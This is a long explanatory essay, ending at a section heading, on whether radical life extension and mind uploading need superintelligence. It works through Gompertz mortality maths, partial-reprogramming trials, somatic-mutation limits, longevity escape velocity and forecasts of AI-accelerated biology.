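# Whether radical life extension and mind uploading require superintelligence, and what they would mean for welfare

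## What are the transhumanist aims, and what would it mean for them to require superintelligence?

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement that advocates using science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The formal definition in *What is Transhumanism?*, a guide from the movement's main membership organisation, Humanity+, lists technologies to eliminate ageing before those to enhance human intellect, physique and psychology. Two of the movement's hopes concern survival: a body that does not age, and a mind that runs on a computer and no longer needs a biological body. Many transhumanists expect artificial intelligence far beyond human ability to fulfil these hopes, which raises the question of whether people could achieve them without it.

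### Where the aims came from

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the movement's roots to the Enlightenment. The eighteenth-century French thinker Condorcet supposed that medicine might improve until people died only from accidents or from a physical decline that came later and later, with no fixed limit. He added that nobody would become immortal, which is still true of the modern aim of radical life extension. Benjamin Franklin wished to lie in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and wake a century later to see what had become of America. In the 1960s, Robert Ettinger turned a similar wish into a programme called cryonics, in which people are frozen at death in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them.

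The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. The organised movement came later. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and in 1990 More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers philosophies that seek to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), partly to make the movement academically respectable. Bostrom's history of transhumanism is a good guide to who proposed what, but its judgements of feasibility are those of an advocate.

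Surveys of the movement are old and rough. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports the Association's 2005 member survey. About 80% thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer, and 78% would consider uploading their minds to computers if they had no other way to continue as conscious persons. The survey offered uploading only as a last resort, so the answers do not show that anyone would prefer it to a healthy body.

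A later online poll by Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, drew 818 responses. Radical life extension was a top ambition for 80.4%, and 56.5% expected accelerating progress and then the Singularity, a point at which self-improving AI would transform the world in a very short time. Pellissier recruited through social-media contacts and transhumanist websites, and nine in ten respondents were men, so the figures describe a group of enthusiasts. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents wanted radically longer lives without expecting a Singularity.

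### A body that does not age, a mind that runs on a computer

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life well beyond the present maximum of about 120 years by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any human reaches, and Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122, holds the record. Life expectancy is the average number of years people would live at the death rates of their time, and at birth it is now about 73 years worldwide. It can rise while maximum lifespan stays the same. If half the children in a village die at birth and everyone else dies at 80, life expectancy at birth is 40. If those children also lived to 80, life expectancy would double, but the maximum would still be 80. A good part of the rise in life expectancy since the nineteenth century came from fewer children dying.

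Ageing appears in statistics as a rising mortality hazard, the chance of dying per year for someone who has lived to a given age. A treatment that stopped ageing completely would hold the hazard flat. With a constant hazard *h*, average remaining life is 1/*h* years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of roughly 0.07% a year, which gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this figure. Half the population would still die within about 990 years, mostly from accidents and violence, so "immortality", a word transhumanists use freely, is inaccurate.

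Uploading, as Bostrom describes it, takes three steps. First, a machine scans a particular brain in sufficient detail. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure. If the procedure works, the result is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An upload is an emulation of a particular person, meant to carry on that person's mental life in a robot body or a virtual world.

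Bostrom (2003) lists the attractions of uploading in version 2.1 of the movement's *Transhumanist FAQ*. Uploads would not age biologically, and they could be restarted from a backup copy after an accident, so even the deaths that remain in the 1,400-year calculation would matter much less. An upload running at a thousand times the speed of a brain would also experience about a thousand years in one calendar year.

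Radical life extension and mind uploading can fail in different ways. Someone whose ageing stops is plainly the same person afterwards. An upload might work perfectly and still not give the person the survival they wanted, because it has no conscious experience or is merely a copy of them. Transhumanists disagree about whether uploading has these problems.

### What counts as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Writers do not always distinguish the two, and Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately leaves the boundary vague. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) gives a stricter definition of superintelligence, in which the fields must include scientific creativity, general wisdom and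 social skills. This rules out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level but could do nothing else. Bostrom also rules out corporations and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual could, they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects.

Oddly, that last exclusion means that a million copies of a human-level AI, working together like a very large research institute, might not count as a superintelligence however much they discovered. If they ended ageing, then by this definition they would have done it without superintelligence.

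The breadth of the definition also matters because AI in late 2026 already outperforms nearly everyone at some narrower tasks. Current systems write software, work through long tasks with little supervision and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They also make mistakes that a careful person would not. "Without superintelligence" therefore means human researchers working with AI of this kind, and with any better AI that is still not generally superior to the best humans.

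### Four claims inside one word

The statement that radical life extension or mind uploading "requires" superintelligence could mean that no amount of human science would ever achieve either. It could mean that human science would achieve them, but only after everyone now alive had died. Or it could mean, loosely, that superintelligence would help, although other means could take its place. People often confuse these meanings with a further claim, that superintelligence would be enough by itself.

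Superintelligence could be unnecessary for reversing ageing in principle, yet necessary for some people alive today to benefit. Suppose that biologists with ordinary tools would learn to reverse ageing in 200 years, and that with superintelligence the therapy would arrive in 30. For humanity over the long run, superintelligence is then helpful but replaceable. For a woman who is 40 today it is necessary, because she would be 70 when the faster therapy arrived and would die long before the slower one. The example does not show that superintelligence is sufficient, since the 30 years might also include clinical trials, building factories and regulatory approval. Whether superintelligence is necessary within a person's lifetime also depends on their age. If the slower route took 60 years instead of 200, the 40-year-old would have to reach 100 to benefit from it, while a ten-year-old would only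 have to reach 70.

Brain preservation could extend the deadline further. If fixing or vitrifying a brain at death preserves the structure that matters, a person could die a century before the therapy exists and still benefit from it. Whether it does is very uncertain, and Bostrom's FAQ concedes that a cryonics contract is far from a guarantee.

Necessity in principle is the hardest of these claims to defend. The same FAQ notes that a human who had enough time and scrap paper and made no errors could compute anything that a computer can. So if a superintelligence could find a therapy by calculation, enough humans working in succession could in principle find it too. A dying patient cannot count on unlimited time or error-free work, but error and delay affect how soon a result comes more than whether it can come at all. The argument covers only the thinking, and medicine also needs experiments,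 but a superintelligence would need them too.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a broader reason to doubt that superintelligence is necessary in principle, the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom says this might be false if some physically possible technology is too difficult to develop even with indefinitely long effort, or if people could develop it but never do. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is necessary in principle has to argue that ending ageing, or uploading, is too difficult for humans however long they try, but not for a superintelligence. The conjecture includes no dates, and it cannot settle that dispute because it does not distinguish human effort from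 machine effort.

The timing of these technologies is of most practical interest but has the weakest evidence. Humanity+ grants that there are often good grounds for thinking a technology will arrive, but only informed guesses about when. The moon landing came sooner than most people expected, while fusion power has fallen short of expectations for decades. To claim that superintelligence is necessary to achieve these aims within a lifetime, one must guess both how long they would take with it and how long they would take without it.

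Some advocates of longer life see hardly any connection between radical life extension and superintelligence. *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*, a short post on the longevity site Fight Aging!, approvingly quotes the futurist Michael Anissimov, who expects people now alive to see radical life extension and thinks it has very little to do with the Singularity. Anissimov compares the two to house mice and raccoons, which are found in the same places only because both live near people. As support, Anissimov cites a demographer's finding that maximum lifespan is rising at an accelerating rate, but such a trend is weak evidence about whether anyone will reach 300.

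Uploading provides a better argument that superintelligence is replaceable. Bostrom describes a trade-off between equipment and understanding, in which coarser scans and weaker computers require more knowledge of neuroscience. With good enough scanning and enough computing power, engineers might be able to upload a mind while knowing only a little more about the brain than scientists knew in 2009. To the extent that equipment can replace insight, a machine that mainly contributes insight is less necessary. However, building the equipment might itself require superintelligence.

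Bostrom states the claim that superintelligence would be enough most clearly in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He argues that a superintelligence could give people an indefinite lifespan, either by stopping and reversing ageing with nanomedicine (medicine that works with molecular-scale machines) or by offering them uploading. It would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so any technology people can already foresee would follow quickly. This assumes that medicine is limited by thinking rather than by the time it takes to observe cells and patients. The argument also covers only what a superintelligence could do, not what it would do. Bostrom himself warns that designers might build one to serve a small group, or give it a mistaken goal by accident, and in either case most people might get no therapy at all. The defensible claim is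 that a superintelligence with the right goals, and with time and permission to experiment, might be enough. Even that would not show that superintelligence is necessary, because something less capable might also be enough.

### What makes a life go well

Neither aim would be worth achieving if the resulting lives went badly. Philosophers use "welfare" to mean what makes a life go well for the one who lives it, as distinct from what makes it useful or admirable to others. There are three main accounts of welfare. According to hedonism, it consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to desire accounts, it is getting what one wants. According to objective-list accounts, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

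Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) shows how far the three accounts can diverge. Its rulers keep the population placid with conditioning, casual sex and a drug called soma, and discourage high art, individuality and romantic love. Hedonism implies that most of these citizens are fairly well off. A simple desire account implies the same, because conditioning has taught them to want what they get, although a stricter version might discount desires planted by other people. An objective-list account implies that their lives are impoverished.

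Transhumanist writers are similarly divided. Pearce, a hedonist, proposes to redesign sentient beings so that differences between degrees of bliss, rather than pleasure and pain, motivate them. The *Transhumanist FAQ* measures progress by people's power to shape their lives according to their own deepest values, which is closer to a desire account. Bostrom worries about a "false utopia", a world that people now would judge desirable but that has lost things essential to human flourishing. This worry fits most easily with an account based on objective goods.

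The choice of an account of welfare affects both aims. Suppose a 600-year-old woman still enjoys her days but finished everything she set out to do long ago. Under hedonism, each further year is a gain for her. Under a desire account, it is a gain only if she still wants something the year can bring, and under an objective list account, only if she keeps learning, loving someone, or making things. The choice matters more for uploads. If they feel nothing, they have no welfare under hedonism, however long they run. They could still have some under a desire account, provided that a mind can want things without feeling anything.

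## Can ageing be slowed or reversed without superintelligence?

Clean water, vaccines and treatments for particular diseases have lengthened life a great deal by lowering the chance of dying at nearly every age, but they have not slowed ageing. An adult's chance of dying still climbs steeply with each decade. This limits how many years a cure for any single disease can add, so radical life extension would need medicine that slows or reverses ageing.

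### Why curing diseases adds so little

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed that the adult mortality hazard grows roughly exponentially with age. In modern notation, Gompertz's law is

h(x) = a·exp(b·x)

where x is a person's age, a sets the overall level of mortality and b sets how fast it rises. The hazard doubles every ln 2 / b years. A common rule of thumb is that it doubles about every eight years, which makes b about 0.087. Li, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality*, fitted the law to the deaths of Canadian women in 2019 and found that the hazard grew by about 10% per year of age, so that it doubled in roughly seven years. The law works from about age 30. Among the very oldest people the hazard rises more slowly, perhaps because the frailest members of each generation have already died.

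Suppose medicine halved the hazard at every adult age. Since a·exp(b·x)/2 equals a·exp(b·(x − ln 2/b)), each adult would face the hazard that someone ln 2/b years younger faces now. With the usual value of b, that is eight years, so 78-year-olds would die at the rate of today's 70-year-olds. Even this very large medical advance would lengthen adults' lives by only about eight years on average.

By the same formula, eliminating a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every adult age would add a little over three years of life, and eliminating nine deaths in ten would add about 27. The gains are small because someone who survives a heart attack at 85 still has the lungs, kidneys and immune system of an 85-year-old.

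A treatment that held the hazard at a healthy 20-year-old's level would set b to zero instead of changing a. Bostrom calculates that people would then live for 1,400 years on average. He considers this conservative, because better medicine and technology could also prevent some deaths from infections, accidents and depression. Even a partial slowing of ageing would greatly reduce the risk of death in old age. If ageing ran at half speed from the age of 30, the hazard would double every 16 years, and a 130-year-old would be as likely to die within the year as an 80-year-old is now.

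Biologists cannot tell from the curve how to change b. Li and colleagues derive the curve from two quite different mechanisms, and both versions fit the Canadian data equally well. In one, failed parts of the body make the remaining parts fail faster. In the other, people start adult life with a stock of vitality and die when it runs out.

### What present trends point to

*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues, is the best-known case against radical life extension in this century. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the world's longest-lived countries (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and in Hong Kong and the United States. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io,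 they used "radical life extension" to mean a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year, which is much easier to reach than lifespans well beyond 120.

They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990, and had almost stopped in the United States even before the Covid pandemic. In the populations they studied, a newborn's average chance of reaching 100 was 5.1% for girls and 1.8% for boys. The chances were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* reprints the calculation behind the paper's title. Death rates at ages 65 and over fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, and an equal fall over the next three decades would raise life expectancy at birth by only 2.5 years. Optimists had predicted a rise of 8.7 years over a period of similar length.

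Olshansky and colleagues also calculated that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death. Under Gompertz's law, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by about 85% to raise life expectancy from 88 to 110.

All of this holds only if ageing continues at its present rate, as Olshansky and colleagues state. They add that nobody can justify a numerical estimate of what future drugs against ageing might do, but they are hopeful about geroscience, the field that tries to prevent many diseases at once by slowing biological ageing.

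Longevity researchers who replied mostly accepted the data but objected to the title. Aubrey de Grey, who heads the LEV Foundation and has argued for decades that medicine can defeat ageing, said the paper gave solid evidence that lifespans will not increase much without breakthroughs, but no reason to call those breakthroughs implausible. Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship made a similar complaint and thought the paper ignored alternatives to drugs, such as replacing worn-out tissue. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 was already alive. Austad said the paper did not affect the bet, because both men had agreed from the start that he could win only if someone learned to slow ageing.

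De Grey is right about the title, because death rates under existing medicine are poor evidence about medicine nobody has yet used. The newsletter writer Ottsjo criticises a sceptic's comparison with the record for running a mile, which has fallen from five minutes to 3:43 in about 150 years without suggesting that anyone will ever run a mile in one minute. The comparison works for unmodified bodies, but a therapy that reversed ageing would be more like a motorcycle, which easily covers a mile in a minute. The death rates don't support advocates of radical life extension either. Matt Kaeberlein, another ageing researcher, expects healthier living to add about two decades at most, and thinks that treating ageing is necessary for going further but may not be sufficient.

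The optimistic forecasts that Olshansky attacks were conditional too. In *Research versus Rhetoric*, Vaupel and Rau (2013) protested that he had quoted their prediction without its condition. They had said that most children born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach 100 if mortality kept falling at its past pace.

More recent forecasts suggest that life expectancy will rise more slowly than it did in the past. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimated how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. It followed each birth cohort through its own life, whereas ordinary life expectancy combines the death rates of different generations in a single year. In the country with the highest life expectancy, cohort life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth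 year from 1900 to 1938. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave a slower rise, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and none predicted that any cohort would live to 100 on average.

Some of these methods have underestimated lifespans before. When Andrade and colleagues applied five of them to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already largely known, the worst method's underestimate was large enough to explain 79% of the shortfall it forecast for later generations. Even so, the slowdown is probably real, because over half of it comes from death rates among children under five, which demographers have already observed. Rich countries now have hardly any deaths at that age left to prevent. That is a good reason to expect slower progress from present medicine, but it is not evidence that old bodies have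 reached a biological limit.

### Making old cells behave like young ones

Scientists can already slow ageing in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing a single gene in worms nearly doubled their lifespan. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, notes that restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes have all extended maximum lifespan in animals, but that nobody has yet put such treatments into practice in humans. These results show that the rate of ageing is not fixed, but worms live for only a few weeks, so we can't infer much from them about how far ageing could be slowed in people.

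Partial reprogramming is more ambitious because it aims to reverse ageing in cells. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA. A neuron in the retina differs from a skin cell because chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, called the epigenome, keep different genes active. These marks change with age. In 2006 the scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins could reset an adult cell to a state like that of an embryonic stem cell.

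Completely resetting cells inside a patient would be disastrous, because an eye whose cells had all become stem cells could not see. Partial reprogramming therefore stops before the cells lose their identity. Researchers put genes for some of the proteins into the cells, switch the genes on until the cells recover youthful patterns of activity, and then switch them off. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that if the genes stay on too long, the cells may stop doing their job or turn cancerous. To reduce the cancer risk, some researchers use only three of Yamanaka's proteins (OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4) and leave out c-MYC, which is strongly linked to cancer.

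The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair believes that ageing results largely from the loss of epigenetic information rather than from irreversible damage. If he is right, one kind of treatment might undo much of ageing at once. In 2020 researchers in his laboratory and their colleagues activated the three genes in mice with damaged optic nerves. Neurons regrew, and both old mice and mice with glaucoma recovered some sight (Ledford 2026, *World-first*). Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences to develop the method. The company later reported that its version, ER-100, reduced nerve damage and loss of visual function in monkeys with an injury resembling a stroke of the optic nerve (Life Biosciences 2024).

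US regulators cleared ER-100 for a first human trial in January 2026, and Life Biosciences (2026) announced in June that the first patient had received it. The trial will include up to 18 people with glaucoma or NAION, a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. A single injection into the eye delivers the three genes inside a harmless virus. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. Patients take it for eight weeks, along with a steroid to prevent inflammation. Kaeberlein told Ledford that the eye is a sensible place to start because an accident there is less likely to kill the patient.

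Life Biosciences (2026) published results in October for the first three patients, all with glaucoma and all on the lowest dose. After 56 days, none had suffered a serious adverse event, and an independent safety board recommended moving to a dose three times as high. Two of the three did better on a visual field test, which measures the faintest light a person can detect at many points in their field of vision. In each of these two, at least 28% of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, meaning they could detect a light about two and a half times fainter than before at those points.

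The results show that doctors can activate these genes in a human eye for eight weeks without immediate disaster, which nobody knew before 2026. They show very little else. If the treatment seriously harmed half of all patients, a group of three would still escape harm one time in eight. Any cancer might take years to appear, which is one reason the trial's Syfrah listing provides for up to five years of follow-up. The improvements in vision are even harder to interpret. Scores on this test depend on attention and practice and vary from visit to visit, especially in damaged parts of the visual field. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving the treatment, and the company reported no untreated group for comparison. The 56 days also cover only the period when the genes were switched on, so nobody yet knows whether the gains last after the genes are switched off.

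A larger trial could settle whether ER-100 improves sight. It would not necessarily show that the treated cells are younger, as the neurobiologist Pete Williams told Ledford, or that the method can lengthen lives. A whole-body treatment would have to reach many kinds of cell, and each might need a different dose to recover without losing its identity. A cancer biologist who co-wrote *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that anyone can do this without serious side effects. Life Biosciences is not attempting a whole-body treatment for now.

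Human scientists took twenty years to get from Yamanaka's discovery to treating the first patient's eye, so this much progress did not require superintelligence. But a 50-year-old who hopes for rejuvenation of the whole body has time for only one or two more steps of that length.

### Damage that reprogramming would leave behind

Reprogramming changes which genes a cell uses but does not correct its DNA, so the mutations that build up in the body's cells over a lifetime would remain. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) asked how long people would live if medicine eliminated every other cause of ageing.

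They began with people who do not age at all and who die at the rate of 30-year-olds in Switzerland. Half of such a population would survive for 1,759 years. This is longer than the 990 years in Bostrom's case, because Swiss 30-year-olds have a hazard of only about 0.04% a year, against his 0.07%. Efimov and colleagues then added mutations that kill cells. In the brain and the heart, where adults replace few or none of the lost cells, the number of survivors falls as

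X(t) = K·exp(−μt)

where K is the starting number and μ is the fraction lost each year, about 0.24% for neurons. When too few cells remain, the organ fails and the person dies.

Deaths from brain failure alone reduced median lifespan to 194 years, and those from heart failure alone reduced it to 208. The liver had little effect because its cells divide and replace dead ones. In simulations that included the liver's stem cells, it never failed within 100,000 years. When Efimov and colleagues combined the brain, heart, liver and airways, the median was 156 years, with a range of 146 to 194 depending on how much the organs decline together.

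These figures are a less firm upper limit than the paper's title suggests. Efimov and colleagues left out cancer caused by accumulating mutations, and mutations that weaken a cell without killing it, both of which would shorten life. But the chance that a mutation kills its cell is very hard to measure, and the predicted survival times vary by a factor of ten to a hundred across the plausible range. The figure of 156 years assumes values near the deadlier end of that range.

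Mutation rates also vary between species. According to *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, cells pick up about 47 single-letter changes to their DNA a year in humans and 796 in mice. If evolution could produce such a large difference, medicine might in principle slow mutation further, although no such treatment is close. Efimov and colleagues think replacing neurons may be the only practical way to extend lifespan beyond 150 years. But a median lifespan of 156 years would already be radical life extension.

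### Longevity escape velocity

Someone could live for centuries without a complete cure for ageing, as long as each treatment keeps them alive until a better one appears. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which this can continue indefinitely, because medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

Suppose a treatment gives a 60-year-old the body of a 40-year-old. At 80, she is biologically 60 again, and the damage the treatment could not repair has built up for twenty more years. If researchers have learned to repair enough of that damage by then, she can go back to 40 a second time. Otherwise, she has gained about twenty years and will then age as people do now.

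By a rough estimate from Gompertz's law, a person's risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age. To cancel that rise and reach escape velocity, medicine must cut the death rate at each age by about 8% every year. In the populations that Olshansky and colleagues studied, death rates after 65 fell by about 1.2% a year. Vaupel and Rau cite a faster decline of at least 3.3% a year among Japanese women aged 80 to 100 in the early 2000s. That is still less than half the rate needed, so steady improvement of the present kind will not reach escape velocity.

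de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues that improvement would not stay steady. He describes a radio debate in which Sinclair tried to calm fears about life extension by saying that medicine could add perhaps 30% to the human lifespan. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared extreme life extension, replied that modest successes in science encourage researchers and often lead to advances far beyond what they expected. De Grey, who wanted what Kass feared, thought Kass was right. He has also claimed that people who will live to 1,000 have already been born.

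Science sometimes works this way, but de Grey's argument depends on it working this way repeatedly and on schedule. Researchers will probably treat the easiest kinds of damage first, so each new round of therapy may be harder to develop than the last. In the mutation model, for example, damage to neurons would still kill most people before age 200 even after medicine had dealt with everything else. Efimov and colleagues say their estimates fall well short of what advocates of escape velocity hope for.

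Progress would also be slow to measure. The website Fight Aging! calls it foolish to bet against radical life extension this century, but accepts that it might take twenty years or more to find out how far a new therapy extends healthy life. People could therefore reach escape velocity without knowing it, or wrongly believe for decades that they had. The German paper *Ethics of a long life* objects that most scientists who study ageing do not aim at radically longer lives, and that talk of living for 1,000 years distracts from what they could achieve soon. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it does not show that escape velocity is impossible.

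### What present AI contributes

The case for escape velocity would be stronger if AI sped up research, and laboratories already use it to look for drugs. In *Longevity science is on the cusp of major breakthroughs thanks to AI*, Oreskovic (2025) reports that Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, had 30 AI-based projects under way. In each, researchers look for proteins that contribute to both a particular disease and ageing, and for drugs that act on them. A company can test such a drug on patients with the disease in a trial of ordinary length, and check for effects on ageing in the same trial.

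Zhavoronkov said that a major milestone would be the first AI-discovered drug to win approval for a disease and then reverse biological markers of ageing in a clinical trial. He was still awaiting it in October 2025. Such a result would not prove that the drug slows ageing, since it might improve the markers in a patient's blood without helping the patient live longer.

A shortage of data also holds this research back. Princess Haya bint Khaled bin Bandar Al Saud of the Hevolution Foundation, which funds research on ageing, complained that doctors usually start screening people when they are already old, although ageing begins much earlier. An AI system cannot recover measurements that nobody took when those patients were 30. It could help decide what to measure in today's 30-year-olds, but they will still take decades to grow old. Zhavoronkov, whose company depends on AI succeeding, expects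 few dramatic results within ten years but many within twenty. On that schedule, a 50-year-old today has a fair chance of living to see them, but most 85-year-olds do not.

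## Would superintelligence end ageing quickly?

Zhavoronkov's twenty-year forecast is about AI that helps human scientists. A superintelligence would do the science itself, and some people expect it to end ageing within a few years of its arrival. But faster thinking helps a great deal with inventing a therapy and much less with proving that it works in people, making enough of it, and delivering it.

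### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed case for fast progress. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology and neuroscience. He writes about what he calls powerful AI, a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is close enough to superintelligence for his argument to apply. He predicts that within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival, biology would make the progress that human scientists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years.

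Amodei thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large population of brilliant AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses they would make them at least ten times as fast as humans. He doubts they could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

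He expects one result to be a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he thinks another doubling in a compressed twenty-first century would be on trend. He adds that some drugs already lengthen maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he told an audience at Davos that the doubling might take only five to ten years. He thinks medicine might reach longevity escape velocity once people live to 150, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

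The lifespan forecast is the weakest part of the essay, because it draws on the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy, much of which came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges. At the pace that Olshansky and colleagues found for people over 65, a century of progress would add only about eight years to life expectancy, however quickly it happened. Neither trend is a good guide to drugs that act on ageing itself. But research that runs ten times as fast will produce a 150-year lifespan in ten years only if human scientists would have managed it in a hundred. If they would have needed 500 years, it will take 50.

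In 2026, Amodei stood by his timetable for curing diseases. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, the kind of discovery his argument depends on. In November, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), he told prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in under ten years. However, IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* notes that he had conceded in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. Gompertz's law also implies that curing all four diseases would add far fewer years of life than ending ageing.

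### From drug combinations to nanorobots

Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, expect AI to lengthen life in stages. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task well, would look for biomarkers of ageing, which are measurements that predict how long a person has left to live. It would also search for good combinations of geroprotectors, which are drugs that slow ageing. Twenty drugs can be combined in more than a million ways, even before varying the dose, and that is too many to test on mice. But programs that play the board game Go learn to recognise promising moves without trying them all, and a similar program might pick out the few combinations worth testing.

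AGI would then give everyone an artificial doctor that checks their biomarkers and adjusts their drugs daily. Household robots would record the results, which would make clinical trials cheaper. Finally, a superintelligence would design nanorobots to replace most of the body's cells within hours or weeks. It would also solve problems that used to take decades "perhaps in moments".

This account sensibly advises that a person need only survive until medicine reaches longevity escape velocity, not until superintelligence arrives. Its argument that AI could outpace ageing is less convincing, because doubling a computer program's power does not halve anyone's risk of dying. Batin and colleagues base that argument on a comparison between the power of AI, which they say doubles every year, and the risk of death, which doubles every seven years of age. They also accept that experiments on human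 ageing take decades, and that doctors may take decades to adopt what laboratories can already do. To shorten the experiments, they rely on finding a biomarker good enough to stand in for survival. Amodei guesses that such a biomarker may be the most important thing missing.

### Missing data and slow bodies

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof can be checked without experiments, often by computer, so faster thinking brings faster results in mathematics. Other sciences also need data from the world, which can take a long time to collect. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner. Ageing research also depends on slow data. Researchers might conclude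 from theory that a drug will keep 70-year-olds alive until 100, but to confirm it they would have to give people the drug and follow them for up to 30 years.

Sceptics about a quick end to ageing make two objections. The first is that the data do not exist. Language models learned to write from billions of examples, but no comparable collection records what happens inside human bodies of every age, ancestry and state of health, and privacy laws make it hard to assemble one. Training a model on every paper about human biology would not fill the gap, just as training it on music criticism would not teach it what music sounds like. The second is that feedback from the body is slow. Chatbot developers can see a bad answer at once and correct the model, but a drug may cause harm ten or twenty years after the first dose.

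Optimists reply that a superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on chips that hold small samples of living tissue. This is a good answer to the lack of data, because the experiments would produce it. Amodei makes the same point more broadly. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new instruments, rather than a program that only analyses existing data. Still, chips can quickly reveal that a drug is poisonous, but not that it causes cancer in old age, because the tissue on them does not spend decades inside a person.

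Short-lived animals such as worms and fish show sooner how a treatment affects a whole body. Zebrafish with altered genes can develop cancer within two to four weeks. A superintelligence could test a therapy on thousands of generations of such animals, but people often respond differently from fish and worms. Batin and colleagues expect drugs that lengthen the lives of mice by 10 to 15% to add perhaps 5% in humans.

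Simulation would meet both objections if it worked, since a computer could run a virtual patient through eighty years overnight. It is also the most speculative reply. Ageing involves chemical events that last a tiny fraction of a second and damage that builds up over decades, and biologists have no short list of laws they can use to calculate the result. Batin and colleagues mention a bacterium that the geneticist Craig Venter built with only 473 genes, of which 149 were not fully understood. A superintelligence would presumably do much better, but it could not be sure that its virtual patients responded to a new therapy as real ones do until some real patients had taken it. Records of people who aged without the therapy could be used to check only how untreated virtual patients age.

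A superintelligence could probably solve the problem of missing data, given laboratories and money. It could reduce the delay in feedback by discarding bad ideas early, but the remaining ideas would still need testing on people.

### How long a trial has to run

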